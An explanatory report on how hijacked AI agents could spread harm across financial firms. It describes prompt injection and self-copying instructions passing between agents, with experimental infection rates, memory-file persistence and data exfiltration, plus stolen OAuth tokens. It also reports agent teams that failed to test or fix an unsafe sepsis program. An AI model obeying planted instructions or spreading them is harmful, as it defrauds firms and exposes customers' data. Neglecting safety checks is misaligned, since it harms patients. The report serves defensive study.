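# How a compromised AI agent could spread harm through banking, insurance and investment

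## What the systems are, how they are connected, and what counts as systemic

An AI agent is software that plans a series of steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, accounts or messages, with people approving few of the steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text and can therefore follow written instructions, answer letters and write computer code. Banks, insurers and investment firms now use agents for jobs ranging from writing software to supporting staff decisions. These firms also lend to one another, hold the same securities and rent computing from the same few companies. Central banks and regulators worry that an attacker who takes over one agent, or something many agents rely on, could do harm well beyond the first victim.

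There is no publicly documented case of a single hijacked AI agent causing a financial crisis. The evidence for parts of that sequence comes from thefts through AI tools, failures at technology suppliers, market crashes that involved no attack, laboratory experiments and a simulation. Combining this evidence requires precise terms, because harm that spreads from firm to firm can look the same from outside as harm that hits many firms at once.

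### Three agents, and which of their actions move money

*Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes agents as systems that add planning, long-term memory and, typically, outside tools to a language model. These tools might let the agent run code, use the internet or place trades. Programs that trade on their own are not new, as the paper points out. They have long been used in high-frequency trading, where data are digital and plentiful and a program gets almost immediate feedback on its decisions. A conventional trading program takes in prices and a handful of other fixed inputs, whereas an agent that reads ordinary language takes in emails, invoices and web pages, so anyone who can get a document in front of it has some chance of influencing it.

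Suppose a customer writes to her bank to dispute a £60 card payment, and an AI agent handles the case. The agent finds the payment, compares it with her usual spending, checks the shop against a list of known frauds, and then either refunds her or passes the case to an employee. Of these steps, only the refund moves money. The agent might also block her card, which moves no money but stops her from making payments with it. Blocking a million cards on the same afternoon would be far more serious than blocking one.

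An insurer's AI agent might handle a claim for a burst pipe by reading the plumber's invoice, looking at the photographs, checking that the policy covers water damage and recommending how much to pay. The agent does not move money itself if an employee releases the payment, but it does if the insurer lets it settle claims under £500 alone.

At an asset manager, which invests other people's savings, an agent could read company accounts overnight and leave the fund manager a summary with a list of suggested trades. Unlike sending an order to the exchange, writing the summary does not move money. But a fund manager who trusts the summary will trade on it, so an attacker who can alter it may not need to touch the trading system. Security specialists call this an integrity attack. The system keeps running but produces wrong output, which is harder to notice than an outage.

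### Failing together without infecting each other

A compromise means that an outsider has gained influence over what a system does, for example through a stolen password, a doctored software update or a misleading document. A fault is a failure that nobody intended. Both can do the same immediate damage, so faults are useful, though imperfect, evidence of what an attack might cause. Unlike a fault, an attacker can choose the worst time, hide the cause and change tactics as defenders respond, but must first gain access to the system.

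The distinction between correlated response and contagion matters more for the financial system. In a correlated response, many systems do the same thing at once because they share a design, a data source or a goal, although none has infected another. In contagion, harm passes from one firm or system to another through a link between them.

Banks can fail together even if they have never lent to one another. Suppose three banks each have £100 million in loans and owe £96 million to depositors and other lenders. The remaining £4 million is capital, the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. All three banks bought the same credit-scoring model, which underrates the risk of lending to restaurants. When the restaurants default, each bank loses £5 million. Each then has £95 million in loans and £96 million in debts, so all three fail on the same day.

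Now suppose that only Bank A used the model, relied on it far more heavily and lost £30 million. It has £70 million left to cover debts of £96 million, including £20 million owed to Bank B. If A's creditors share equally in what remains, each recovers about 73p in the pound. Bank B loses £5.4 million, more than its capital, and fails too. Bank C had lent £20 million to B, but B's shortfall is only £1.4 million on debts of £96 million, so C loses about £0.3 million and survives.

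Only the second story is contagion. Without the loans between the banks, all three would still fail in the first story, but B would survive in the second. Losses of £15 million, spread evenly by a shared model, brought down three banks, while a £30 million loss at a single bank brought down two. Real bankruptcies add legal costs, hurried sales and frightened depositors, so contagion can spread further than these figures suggest. If an attacker had altered the model on purpose, the supplier would have been compromised, but the first story would still not be contagion, because no bank's failure would have caused another's.

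The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. In its November 2026 assessment, it examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information and when agents interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Systemic risk is the risk that disruption stops the financial system from providing services the economy needs, such as payments, credit and insurance. The size of a loss is a poor guide to whether it is systemic. An investment fund can lose billions without interrupting wages or card payments, while a failure at a firm that processes payments for hundreds of banks could stop both, even if the losses were much smaller. Whether a disruption is systemic depends largely on how long it lasts and whether customers can switch to another provider. The failure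 of three banks would be systemic if only four served the country, but not if there were three thousand. There is no agreed threshold at which problems at several firms become a systemic crisis.

### Six routes

Harm can travel between financial firms in at least six ways, and only some of them have anything to do with AI.

The most novel connection is the message from one agent to another. For example, an insurer's claims agent asks a repair company's agent for a quotation and reads the reply. The reply could contain a prompt injection, which is a command planted in material that a language model was only supposed to read. If the claims agent follows the command, it may then pass the same text on to other systems. The spread grows if each compromised system compromises more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. This average is called the reproduction number.

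With delegated access, an attacker does not need to fool a second model. A firm gives an agent or an outside tool a way into its accounts, such as a password, a digital key or authority to make payments up to a limit. Anyone who controls the agent or tool can then use that access. The receiving system accepts the valid credentials and works as designed. Systems form a trust chain when each accepts the identity, access or output of the one before it without checking again, and the whole chain is only as secure as the system with the weakest checks.

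Firms are also connected through shared data. Thousands of them may read the same news service, price feed or credit file, so an attacker who compromises only that source can get a false entry to all of them within moments. Each firm's response can be sensible given what it has read.

A shared supplier is an outside company whose software, model or data many financial firms use. It may run part of their operations, so an outage there halts its customers at the same time, and a bad update can cause errors at all of them at once. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature for the European Central Bank (ECB), examines this dependence. According to a summary in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the feature finds that the same technology can expose institutions to shared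 risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank that scores borrowers and a fund that picks shares may both depend on one model.

Market prices connect firms that share no technology and have no contracts with each other. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of shares, £90 million of it bought with borrowed money, under a loan agreement that caps the debt at 90% of the holdings. If prices fall by 2%, the shares are worth £98 million and the fund's own stake shrinks to £8 million. Under the cap, that stake supports only £80 million of shares, so the fund must sell £18 million worth, nearly a fifth of its holdings. Its selling lowers prices further, which pushes other borrowers with the same shares past their own limits and forces them to sell too. This spiral of forced selling and falling prices is called a fire sale. Herding, in which traders copy each other instead of acting on their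 own information, can cause a similar slide without any debt.

Aldasoro and colleagues link early rule-based trading programs to cascades and herding in the American stock market crash of 1987, and argue that machine learning has since increased the danger of uniform behaviour. In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents that respond in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress.

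The last and oldest route is the debts and deposits that link firms, as with Banks A, B and C. Harm can also spread this way to firms that seem well protected. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that if AI-related share prices fell, banks might suffer even with little direct exposure, because they have strong links with non-banks (funds and other firms that lend and invest).

These routes can combine. An attacker might tamper with a supplier's model, the model might lead dozens of funds to sell, falling prices might ruin a borrower, and the borrower's bank might take the loss. Only the first step is an attack on AI. The later steps are ordinary finance, so episodes that didn't involve AI can be good evidence about them, but they provide no evidence about the first step.

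Kerbl (2025), in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, compared the assessments of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements, the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. The risks these institutions raised most often included opaque models, herding, cyber risk and the concentration of suppliers. Agents that infect other agents were not on that list, though "cyber risk" is broad enough to cover them.

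### How far adoption has gone

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. The Bank ran the survey jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey and 58% in 2022. The detailed questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

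That 80% needs unpacking, because the survey's idea of an agent includes systems that only advise. Firms could report more than one level of autonomy:

| What the agents may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a human decision | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
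| Start and carry out actions with limited live human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The 46% may interest an attacker more than the 2% that press coverage has focused on, which is about two firms. An agent that follows fixed rules still acts, and the rules limit the damage only if whoever wrote them foresaw the misuse. Staff productivity tools and coding assistants were the most common types of agent. No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. But a coding agent may help write the software that initiates payments.

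The technology behind these systems has changed quickly. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of AI uses. Two years later, according to DIGIT, generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of reported systems. The categories do not match exactly, but the direction is clear enough. The shift matters because prompt injection can reach systems that read free text.

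Firms have also come to depend more on outside suppliers, especially for their most important systems. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 survey, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, though this does not measure their share of computing power. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that only 24% of firms in the survey said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security, an example of a trust chain.

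The two regulators presented these numbers as evidence about the firms that took part, and cautioned against close comparison between years because the respondents and the questions changed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a broader survey from early 2025 in which just 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI, when the regulators' latest figure was 75%. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, which probably explains much of the gap. The higher figure seems the better guide to systemic risk, because the failure of a large bank matters more than that of a small mortgage broker.

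Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 81% of financial firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level and 40% were at an advanced stage, twice the share among regulators. Fewer firms have adopted agents. In the global survey that the law firm Burges Salmon discusses in *An eye on AI in financial services*, over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only around 21% had moved beyond pilots. Burges Salmon thinks most of those are financial technology companies rather than established institutions.

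Weistroffer's feature, as reported by EconoTimes, describes euro area banks and asset managers increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. About 20% of European Union enterprises across all industries used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than the year before. According to the feature, surveys differ too much in their definitions and populations to be compared directly, and better data on AI use are needed. The feature also notes that a bank that avoids AI altogether can still be exposed to it through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing.

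### What already links firms, and what remains a plan

All these surveys measure activity inside firms. The figures DIGIT reports don't show how often one firm's agents exchange messages with another's, which is the measure we would most like to have.

In trading, people still make the decisions. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. By November, little had changed at the leading firms. 凤凰网, relaying a Financial Times report, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater as firms that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Language-model agents from rival firms therefore do not yet trade against each other at scale. Older automated trading already exists, as do the debts, common holdings and common suppliers through which a mistake by one firm's agent would reach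 the others.

Consumers may let agents make payments before banks do. In June, Breeden said that shoppers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations, and that humans still made the payment. Since then OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has launched personal agents called Dots, which can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, has a rival agent called Muse. In October it told investors and reporters that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much money the agents spend. But a Dot with a connected payment account is a clear example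 of delegated access, and no bank supervises the security of the customer who owns it.

The rules for such agents are mostly still being planned. The FCA plans a framework for agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The trade association techUK wants a dedicated group to write practical guidance on governing agents, according to its *Agents of Change* (2026). AI companies and payment systems are developing their own protocols for agents to deal with merchants and with each other. Breeden listed the remaining questions: how a user can securely authorise an agent to make many transactions, who pays when one of them is fraudulent, and how to keep the competing protocols from splitting the market into closed systems.

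## Experiments in which one language-model agent misleads the next

A language model receives all its input as one stream of text and uses all of it to decide what to do next. When an agent at a bank handles a disputed payment, that stream includes the bank's instructions, the customer's letter, the card records and any messages from other agents. Ordinary software keeps commands apart from data, so a database can store the sentence "refund every customer" without acting on it. Developers try to build a similar separation into language models by labelling the operator's text and training the model to give it priority. This usually works but is not guaranteed to, so the model may still follow a sentence in the customer's letter that reads like an instruction.

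According to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), this weakness matters more as agents gain access to other apps and the power to act for the user. A month later the company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Defences have improved since. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, while its previous models were highly vulnerable to an automated attacker it had trained. The success rate of attacks on one generation of models may therefore be a poor guide to the next, and attackers' tools improve too.

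### How an instruction gets from one agent to another

An instruction planted in a repair company's quotation can spread only if the insurer's claims agent follows it and also reproduces it in something it writes, such as a summary for the payments team. A second agent must then read the summary and follow the instruction. If the first agent clears its working memory between jobs, the instruction must also survive in a file or stored note until the agent next writes something. Each step can fail. If, for example, the first agent has an 80% chance of following the instruction and a 50% chance of then reproducing it, and the next agent has a 50% chance of following it, the instruction passes in only 20% of cases.

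Harm can also spread without the malicious instruction being copied. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, describe a compliance agent that reads a planted command to approve all requests. It reports an approval to the coordinating agent, which forwards it without rechecking. The coordinator receives only a false conclusion from an agent it trusts, and never sees the command. Such a conclusion can do damage further down the chain, but it tends to weaken with distance because it doesn't include an instruction to pass it on. A self-copying command does include one, so it can spread without weakening.

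In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi gave an early demonstration of instructions that copy themselves between AI agents. They built email assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and retrieved them when drafting new ones, then tested them on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that a poisoned message could reproduce its instructions in new emails and attach sensitive details from the victim's correspondence. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Nobody had to click on anything, but the software had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed the same kind of copying between agents that work together, even when they did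 not share all their messages.

### The arithmetic of spread

Whether a one-in-five chance of taking up the instruction leads to an outbreak depends on how many other agents each compromised agent reaches. If each reaches four clean agents, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The first compromised agent leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, then 0.512, and so on. The average total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 compromised agents, including the first.

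At a 40% chance of passing, the reproduction number is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, so each round is larger than the last. The tenth round would bring about 110 new cases if enough clean agents remained. Doubling the chance from 20%, where the average was five cases in total, produces growth that stops only when targets run out or somebody intervenes.

These are averages, and chance matters a good deal at the start. Even at a reproduction number of 1.6, about 23% of outbreaks that begin with one agent die out on their own if the four contacts are independent. A reproduction number below 1 can still be dangerous, because an attacker who plants the instruction with 1,000 agents at 0.8 can expect about 5,000 compromised agents in the end.

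In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Wang and Saxena apply similar reasoning to trading agents. They argue that, at published injection rates, one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents used the frontier model that best resisted indirect injection in one benchmark. Ten readers are enough whenever the chance of the instruction passing to each reader exceeds 10%. But an injection benchmark normally records whether a model follows a planted instruction once, not whether it also reproduces the instruction in a form that works on the next reader. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the reproduction number as something to estimate for each deployment, because repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure all change the threshold. That seems right, and it makes experiments that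 follow an instruction through several agents more useful than single-step tests.

### Following an instruction through many agents

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tracked how both ideas and actions spread from agent to agent. In one set of experiments, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread by private message. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes, such as whale welfare, spread more widely.

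The team also ran chains of up to ten hops, or transfers from one agent to the next. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their working memory, keeping only what they had written to files. The researchers tested four actions, ranging from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Haiku had resisted the openly harmful ideologies, but it passed on damaging actions when the message presented them as useful housekeeping. This result is more worrying for a bank, because a fraudulent payment instruction would presumably look like routine work.

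Agents spread the instruction more often when they stored it in a file that the software loads at the start of every session. This happened in 88% of cases, and those agents infected 55% of the agents they met. When the instruction was stored in another file, the rate was 17%, mostly because the agent never mentioned it again. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that spread grows when each agent meets more than roughly 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of passing on the instruction. That threshold is about two meetings at 55% and six at 17%.

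Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions stopped nearly all transmission, and the warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop messages to get past it. Some agents that had received the warning persuaded the infected agent to delete the self-spreading instruction. Giving agents a job also reduced transmission, largely because infected agents worked on their tasks and didn't pass the message on. Capability alone didn't reliably predict resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku.

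*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a harder test, because its agents could not talk to each other. Each person in a simulated workplace or household had a private assistant with its own memory, and the assistants read and wrote files only when their users asked them to. The researchers planted an instruction in one file and followed it through 36 workflows, each with 3 to 12 assistants. In the main version, an outside service controlled by the attacker restored the instruction's wording each time an infected assistant wrote a new file. The team then repeated the test in three larger settings, each with 30 assistants and three planted files.

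| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance of taking up the goal after reading an infected file | Reach among 30 assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 90–100% |

Even the most resistant model usually adopted the goal once it had read an infected file. Assistants often failed to reproduce the instruction in their own files, which slowed the spread because clean assistants came across it less often. In the larger settings, each assistant infected early on passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average. That number later fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out.

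Infected assistants varied widely around the average. About 53% infected no others, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. One file kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Wiping an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file was still in circulation. At a financial firm, the nearest equivalent might be a widely used template or research note, and checking the few most-read documents first would take less work than checking everything.

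Nearly all the infected assistants (96–100%) also sent files to the attacker's service, so the attack steals data too. The connection to that service is an obvious thing for defenders to block. A firm that lets its agents contact only approved outside addresses removes the mechanism behind these results. The instruction could then spread only through the assistants' own copying, which garbles it a little more each time they pass it on.

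### Does the shape of the network matter?

In the coding experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infection dropped sharply when the first agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. That agent often accepted the instruction, but it spread no further. An instruction passed along a chain can fail at each step, whereas the central agent in a star exchanges messages with all the others and can send it to everyone at once. *BlindGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting compromised agents, rates the star as high-risk for this reason and describes spread along a chain as relatively slow.

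An attack that spreads slowly can still succeed, however. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports attacks on groups of five agents built with different frameworks, which are software kits for assembling agent teams. After five rounds, the success rate was 96% in a chain built with LangChain and 94% in one built with MetaGPT. In two star-shaped groups, it was 42% with CrewAI and nearly 100% with LangGraph. The way a framework passes and presents messages may matter as much as how the agents are connected.

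In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a network's shape by giving all five agents the same model and task. They replaced some agents' answers with sexist ones, for example that a woman could not earn more than $50,000, and counted how many later decisions changed. Chains and cycles were the most vulnerable. With one of the Gemma models, tampering with the first agent in a chain changed 17% of later decisions, and tampering with the fourth, just before the final decision, changed 30%. In networks where every agent heard from three or four others, few decisions changed until the researchers had corrupted four of the five agents.

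In the star network, the central agent had the most influence. With the small model Qwen3-8B, corrupting the central agent's first answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's later ones. Corrupting one to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent. *BlindGuard*, however, warns that a compromised outer agent can easily push misleading content to the central agent, which then distributes it.

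The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of harm spread differently. An agent that receives answers from four others can go with the majority when one of them is wrong. But a self-copying instruction can spread if just one agent that reads it follows it, and more connections expose more agents to it. A bank that links its agents densely so that they can check each other's conclusions may therefore protect itself against errors while helping self-copying instructions spread. I know of no experiment that compares the two in the same network.

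### Two experiments in a financial setting

Paul and Nandy built a team of six agents to analyse company filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. The agents had separate roles in document retrieval, calculation, compliance checking, analysis, writing and coordination. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variants of each. Instructions hidden in documents and other outside material made an agent exceed its role in 43% of attempts, and instructions in messages between agents did so in 31%.

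Requiring agents to sign their messages cryptographically and record where the content came from cut the second figure to 2.8%. Filters between agents, limits on each agent's tools and a monitor for unusual traffic cut the success rate for all attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%, and added less than a quarter of a second to the workflow. The drop for signed messages should be read with caution, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already followed a planted instruction can still sign its output. The models date from 2024. For each kind of attack, the paper gives the highest rate among three models, so 31.2% is closer to a worst case than an average.

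In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested false data instead of false instructions. Their simulated trading desk had three analysts, one each for social media, news and company accounts, plus a coordinator, a risk controller and an agent that placed the trades. The researchers replayed the market of November 2021 and fed the social-media analyst fake negative posts about Apple. As fake posts rose from 15% to 75% of what it read, the analyst's forecast fell further below its normal level. The coordinator's forecast moved only about half as far, because the other two analysts still had sound information. Even so, the desk's return for the month was up to 4.4 percentage points lower than without the attack.

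A single agent that read all three sources itself did worse, losing 5.2 to 6.2 points. Adding a second coordinator limited the loss to 2.4 points, and two designs that forced the agents to weigh conflicting evidence kept it to 1.3 or less. In a repeat of the test with another small model, the ordinary team's advantage over the single agent disappeared at the highest shares of fake posts. With 75% fake posts, the team lost 6.1 points and the single agent 4.7. The more elaborate designs still helped. The experiment covered only one stock for one month, so it is weak evidence for any particular figure, but it does show that splitting a job among agents can weaken an error as well as pass it on.

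Neither experiment involved one firm's agents infecting another's. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, suggests that a self-copying instruction could carry malicious trading orders through a financial network before any one agent's safety checks reacted, but this is still conjecture.

### Do neighbouring agents catch the error?

Sua and colleagues' coordinator corrected part of the error because it had other evidence. Agents that share a task don't always look for such evidence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The experiments involved no attacker. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95%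 of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behaviour was therefore hard to predict from how the model behaved alone or in a team on a different task.

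The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The link was weaker in the news task.

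Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

An attacker could exploit the same gap. In an insurer's claims process, one agent might check that an invoice is complete, another that the policy covers the damage and a third that the payment is within its limit. All three could do their jobs correctly without checking that the repair company exists. Srinivasan and colleagues studied cooperative Claude agents facing an awkward trade-off, so their results show that checking can be weak, but not how often a planted instruction would get past it.

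### Why the danger between firms may be smaller

Most of these agents exchanged free text. Financial firms, by contrast, send each other much of their data in fixed formats, in which one field holds an amount and another an account number, and software can reject a sentence entered where a figure belongs. This check doesn't cover comment fields or documents that one agent attaches for another to read, and it can't catch a false figure in the correct format.

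Laboratory networks are also unusually uniform. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, every assistant in a workflow ran the same model, and the researchers developed the planted instruction separately for each model. Suppose an instruction has a 40% chance of passing to each agent that runs one particular model and no chance of passing to any other agent. If only two of the four agents it reaches run the susceptible model, instead of all four, the reproduction number falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Firms that all rent the same model lose the protection that a mix of models provides.

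Finding an instruction that works can also be expensive. The researchers needed 4,002 trial runs to find one that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, and they gave up on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. They don't take that failure as proof that Grok 4.6 is immune, and a criminal group targeting a bank might be willing to spend much more.

Filters help, but they also raise false alarms. An off-the-shelf classifier caught every memory infected by the main instruction in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. *AgentWorm* (2026), which studied self-spreading attacks on several models, lists other obstacles outside the laboratory: ordinary messages dilute the planted text, people may notice odd requests, and many operators restrict what their agents can change. *AgentWorm* predicts that real attacks will spread more slowly than those in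 its experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could not develop a message that spread well through its posts alone. On the real site, they found several attempts but no very successful spread.

Human approval offers only limited protection. Hardly any firms in the Bank of England's October survey had agents that could act with little live human involvement, and that involvement should prevent many fraudulent payments. But a claims handler who approves a £400 payment is checking the payment, not every sentence in the file that the agent sends to the repairer. The assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* read and wrote only when a person asked them to, and the instruction still got through.

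None of these experiments measured a reproduction number between real financial firms. Instructions probably pass less often across most links between firms than they did in the laboratory, and the number of contacts between firms' agents is still unknown. An attacker with a stolen access token, the digital key that lets one program into another, can get in without having one agent mislead the next.

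## Two thefts that used an AI tool's access: Drift in 2025 and Binance in 2026

Access tokens let people give a program access to their accounts without giving it their passwords. Suppose an insurer wants the chat agent on its website to recognise existing customers. An administrator logs in to the insurer's customer database, which an outside company hosts, and approves the connection. That company then sends the chat agent's supplier a token, a long string of characters that stands for the approval. The supplier attaches the token to each request, and the database returns the requested records if the approval covers them. This arrangement is called delegated access, and many online services set it up through a standard called OAuth.

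Most such tokens work for whoever holds them. The database checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers the request, but not whether the chat agent or a thief sent the request. An access token often expires within hours, so the database company usually issues a refresh token as well. The supplier, or a thief who copies the refresh token, can exchange it for new access tokens for months without the administrator having to approve the connection again.

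The database accepts the supplier's requests because the insurer once approved them, and the insurer relies on the supplier to keep the token safe. Each extra tool gives thieves another place to steal a token from. If every supplier had a 2% chance of losing its tokens in a given year, and the thefts were independent, a firm with five suppliers would have about a 10% chance of at least one theft that year. With 50 suppliers, the chance would be about 64%. AI agents are likely to make this worse, because they need to read a firm's records or act on them to be of much use.

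### How the Drift tokens exposed hundreds of companies

The software company Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent for sales and marketing teams. Many users connect it to Salesforce, which hosts customer databases. According to the law firm MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

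From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruders used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from the Salesforce databases of Drift's customers. According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), the intruders counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a database and exported records. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. Salesforce responded to the intruders' requests because the tokens were valid, not because of a flaw in its core platform.

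Google's researchers think the passwords and keys were the main target. People sometimes paste a password into a support request, so a token that opens a customer database can also expose passwords that are far more valuable. It is less clear how often the thieves managed to use what they found.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, though fewer may have lost data. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives a similar scale. Google's advisory doesn't name the victims or sort them by industry, and there is no reliable count of the banks, insurers and investment firms among them. The case shows directly that attackers can use access stolen from one company to reach others, but it applies to finance mostly by analogy.

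The theft reached 700 organisations through one supplier because Salesloft kept tokens for all its customers in one place. Few of those customers would have held tokens for hundreds of others, so a second round of thefts could not have grown at anything like the same rate, and 700 should not be treated as a reproduction number.

Cutting off the thieves took several steps. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app store. Salesforce later disabled its connections to all Salesloft products, according to the security company Field Effect. But Drift also held tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had used some of these on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told Drift's customers to treat every token stored with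 Drift as potentially compromised.

Revoking a token doesn't cancel passwords that the thief has already found with it. Each customer had to search its own records for exposed passwords and change them, which required knowing what had happened. Salesloft announced a security issue on 20 August but said little more until Google published its findings six days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*.

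Nothing in these accounts suggests that the intruders gave the chat agent any instructions. Tokens from a calendar app with the same access would have worked just as well. Drift is relevant to AI agents because of the access it held.

### From a fake job interview to $6.3 billion

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. According to the account Binance published on 3 November, an engineer on the team that develops its wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a program in June that hackers had tampered with. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the engineer was trying to install a popular AI coding tool. An unnamed source cited in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*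 (2026) said the malicious version appeared in an advertisement above the real one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team and in what roles.

In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company and met its supposed chief executive by video. At the second interview, the recruiters set an assignment. Its files contained malware that Binance's security software missed. Binance says it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attempts during the year.

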